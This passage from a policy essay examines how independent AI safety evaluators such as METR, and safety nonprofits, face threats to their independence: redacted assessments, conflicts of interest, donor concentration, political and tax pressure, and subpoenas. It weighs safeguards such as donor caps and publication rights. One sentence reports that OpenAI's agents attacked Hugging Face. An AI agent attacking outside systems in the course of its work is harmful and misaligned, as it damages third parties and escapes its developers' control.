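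Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said competitors could have used the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

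Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research would help its competitors, and many safety groups would not want that either. Evaluators can also leak information. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they saw nothing sensitive. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything embarrassing about a company's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR thought readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal", according to Brinsa.

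The public still learned something from the assessment that Anthropic had not disclosed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that figure. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It could not have made the comparison without access to that version.

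#### Does access make evaluators too gentle?

METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic before, writing in May that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Anthropic kept working with METR after the first of these reviews and gave it more access.

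That is some evidence that a company will tolerate criticism, but this company wants a reputation for safety. A developer that could not tolerate criticism would never let METR do such a review.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave. He is right about this difference, but it is mainly an argument for giving evaluators legal powers, because even without them an evaluator can find out things that nobody else outside the company knows.

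### Jobs and friendships

One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to METR's own disclosures. The AEF-1 question covers only whether evaluation staff work for the company at the same time, so METR could truthfully answer no. Another METR staff member, credited in a report that covered OpenAI, had recently left that company, and the checklist did not record this either. Scientific journals commonly ask about past interests too. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

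Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people being audited would normally disqualify an auditor.

It is hard to say how much any of this changes findings. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic may go easy on the company, but may also want to impress it by finding a serious flaw. Former employees know where to look for problems. A four-year ban on people with company ties would exclude many people who can do the work, while moving someone in job talks to a different project has almost no downside.

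### Do wealthy donors manufacture the alarm?

A few donors provide most of the money for AI safety groups, and the political attack on these groups starts from that fact. Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented hundreds of organisations with such funding. David Sacks calls the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and says it promotes regulation that would weaken the United States against other countries. On this account, the many experts raising the alarm only appear independent, because the same few rich people fund them.

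Part of this criticism is reasonable. Ten reports that all depend on Coefficient Giving are not ten independent opinions. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that publicity about catastrophe can change what people believe, so donors who pay for such publicity probably increase public concern somewhat.

But a claim can be true whoever paid to spread it. OpenAI itself confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after such incidents. A donor's publicity campaign is unlikely to make companies in a close race do that. The leading companies may support certain laws because the rules burden smaller competitors, as critics can argue, but that wouldn't explain why they slowed their own training.

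The donors have also funded both sides of the argument. Coefficient reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). It later funded Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI. This funding doesn't fit well with the view that the donors are outsiders, or with the view that they are campaigning to stop AI.

### The campaign of September 2026

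In September 2026, just after several AI industry leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax comparable to "Russiagate". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. According to Scribner, the administration mainly argued that such views would make the United States fall behind China.

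The label fits some groups much better than others. EPIC and Public Citizen existed long before effective altruism, and Humans in Control recruits people worried about their jobs and children. RAND may be among the groups most exposed to a hostile administration. Unlike PauseAI, which has no federal contracts, it gets most of its income from the federal government, including the Defense Department, and it has also taken money from Coefficient.

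Independence is especially important for evaluators, because governments need to trust them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found widespread questions about the field's independence and its science. Yet the White House has obtained a pledge from AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and groups with ties to effective altruism have much of the relevant experience.

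Companies can avoid the association with effective altruism by hiring evaluators with a different background. Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture as well as METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Accenture has no reputation for effective altruism, but it sells services to large companies and has reason to want more contracts from them. Replacing METR with firms like Accenture would remove the political objection but raise doubts about the evaluators' commercial independence.

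### Tax status and frozen donations

Besides insulting nonprofits, the Trump administration can use the tax system against them. In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum directing the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to make sure no tax-exempt organisation was financing political violence. A year later, Democrats were investigating a reported plan to have the IRS target left-leaning nonprofits, according to Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'* (2026). There is no public sign that the plan has affected any AI group.

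A 501(c)(3) that lost its status would owe tax on its surplus, and its donors could no longer deduct their gifts. The law bars the president and most cabinet members from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and a group can challenge the loss of its status in court. But even an audit that finds nothing takes up a small group's time, and donors may hesitate to give until it ends.

The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group with no particular connection to AI, shows how quickly an accusation can cut off a source of funding. The Justice Department charged it with fraud in April 2026. No court had convicted it and the IRS had not revoked its tax-exempt status, but Vanguard Charitable, Fidelity Charitable and Charles Schwab's DAFgiving360 stopped letting donors use their platforms to support it. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund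 Charities*, found that major sponsors of donor-advised funds had kept paying other institutions that were under severe legal scrutiny. A former lawyer for Vanguard Charitable said sponsors made such decisions to protect their reputations.

Donor-advised funds handle about a quarter of all individual giving in the United States, and much of the new money from Anthropic's employees may pass through them. A fund's sponsor legally controls the money and could stop grants to an AI safety group that is indicted, even if the donors still want to give. The group could then lose part of its income within weeks, long before a trial.

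### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit against its restructuring to demand documents from its nonprofit critics. NBC News counted at least seven that received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin of Encode at home. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was sponsoring. The Midas Project had to say which journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees it had talked to about the restructuring.

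OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. That question was fair for some of them, such as the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had given $10 million in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project both said they had received no money from Musk, and messages about a state bill had little to do with the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

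The subpoenas did not stop SB 53 or silence Encode, and the publicity probably hurt OpenAI. The Midas Project had a more lasting problem. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers refused to cover it afterwards. The subpoena's demand for its contacts may also have frightened off potential sources, though nobody can know how many.

### Which safeguards work?

#### A cap on each donor

A group could refuse to take more than, say, 25% of its income from any one donor, so that it could survive losing one. But the AI safety field could not adopt such a cap quickly. Funders other than Coefficient expect to give about $780 million in 2026. If every recipient applied the cap and nobody else gave more, Coefficient could give at most $260 million of its expected $1 billion, and the field's total funding would fall from $1.78 billion to $1.04 billion.

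A cap is more practical for evaluators and watchdogs, whose usefulness depends most on public trust, than for a laboratory developing safety methods. It should also apply to the combined donations of people whose fortunes come from the same company. Otherwise an evaluator could get all its funding from five early Anthropic employees, 20% from each, and still meet the rule.

#### Disclosure

Disclosure takes little effort, and it would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. Bak-Coleman wants AEF-1 to cover recent work and job offers, as conflict-of-interest rules in other fields do. Bak-Coleman also points out that medical journal editors fit their policy onto about a page, while AEF-1 takes around 19.

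But telling people about a bias does not remove it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 experiment. Advisers helped others guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough. The advisers may have felt that the warning freed them to exaggerate. Disclosure is therefore most useful when someone can act on it, for example by taking a conflicted evaluator off the project.

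#### Refusing company money

METR, like Bits of Freedom, can refuse company money because other donors support it. Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Neither policy covers access, which probably influences METR more than a fee would.

#### Publication rights

Publication terms have improved more than any other safeguard. In October 2025, METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of how the company tested an open-weight model. METR was still working with OpenAI under such terms in June 2026. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. By November, Anthropic could remove confidential facts, but METR could disclose the removals and kept control of its conclusions.

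The contract should settle this before the work starts, because an evaluator has much less bargaining power once it has found something embarrassing. The right to disclose that material was redacted is valuable, but readers still can't see the evidence. Cotra, who worked on the OpenAI investigation, argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. One remedy would be to give the full version to a regulator such as the EU's AI Office, or to a second evaluator that could say whether it agreed.

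Someone other than the company's managers could also choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can ask for an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Using that power would be a small burden on Anthropic and would partly answer the complaint that companies pick their own evaluators.

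#### Legal defence funds

A shared fund suits legal attacks because they are rare but expensive. If 100 groups each paid $10,000 a year, the fund could answer four subpoenas a year at $250,000 each. It could not cover a long legal battle like the one that reportedly cost Media Matters $15 million, or 15 years of contributions. For that, members would need a large donor or law firms willing to work for free.

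Investigative journalists already have a similar programme, Reporters Shield, which started in 2023 and defends its members against lawsuits meant to silence them. The US Agency for International Development promised it up to $9 million, and the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. A defence fund for AI groups should not depend on a government that may be attacking them.

#### Donors in more than one country

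Money from several countries protects a group if one government turns against its donors. The AI safety field already gets some money from outside the United States, from Jaan Tallinn in Estonia and Macroscopic Ventures in Switzerland. Europe's digital-rights groups are more exposed to US politics than they may appear, since many of the foundations behind the European AI & Society Fund are American. If political pressure in the United States made those foundations cautious, groups in Warsaw or Athens could lose grants over a dispute they had no part in.

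Foreign money brings legal and political risks. Foreign nationals may not pay for American election campaigns, so a super PAC cannot take foreign money. Opponents also find foreign donors easy to attack. Hungary's government, for example, used foreign funding as a reason to investigate its critics. A group can reduce the political risk by setting up a legally separate organisation in each country, with its own board and mostly local donors. That means paying for two sets of accounts and two directors, which GovAI can afford and Homo Digitalis probably cannot.
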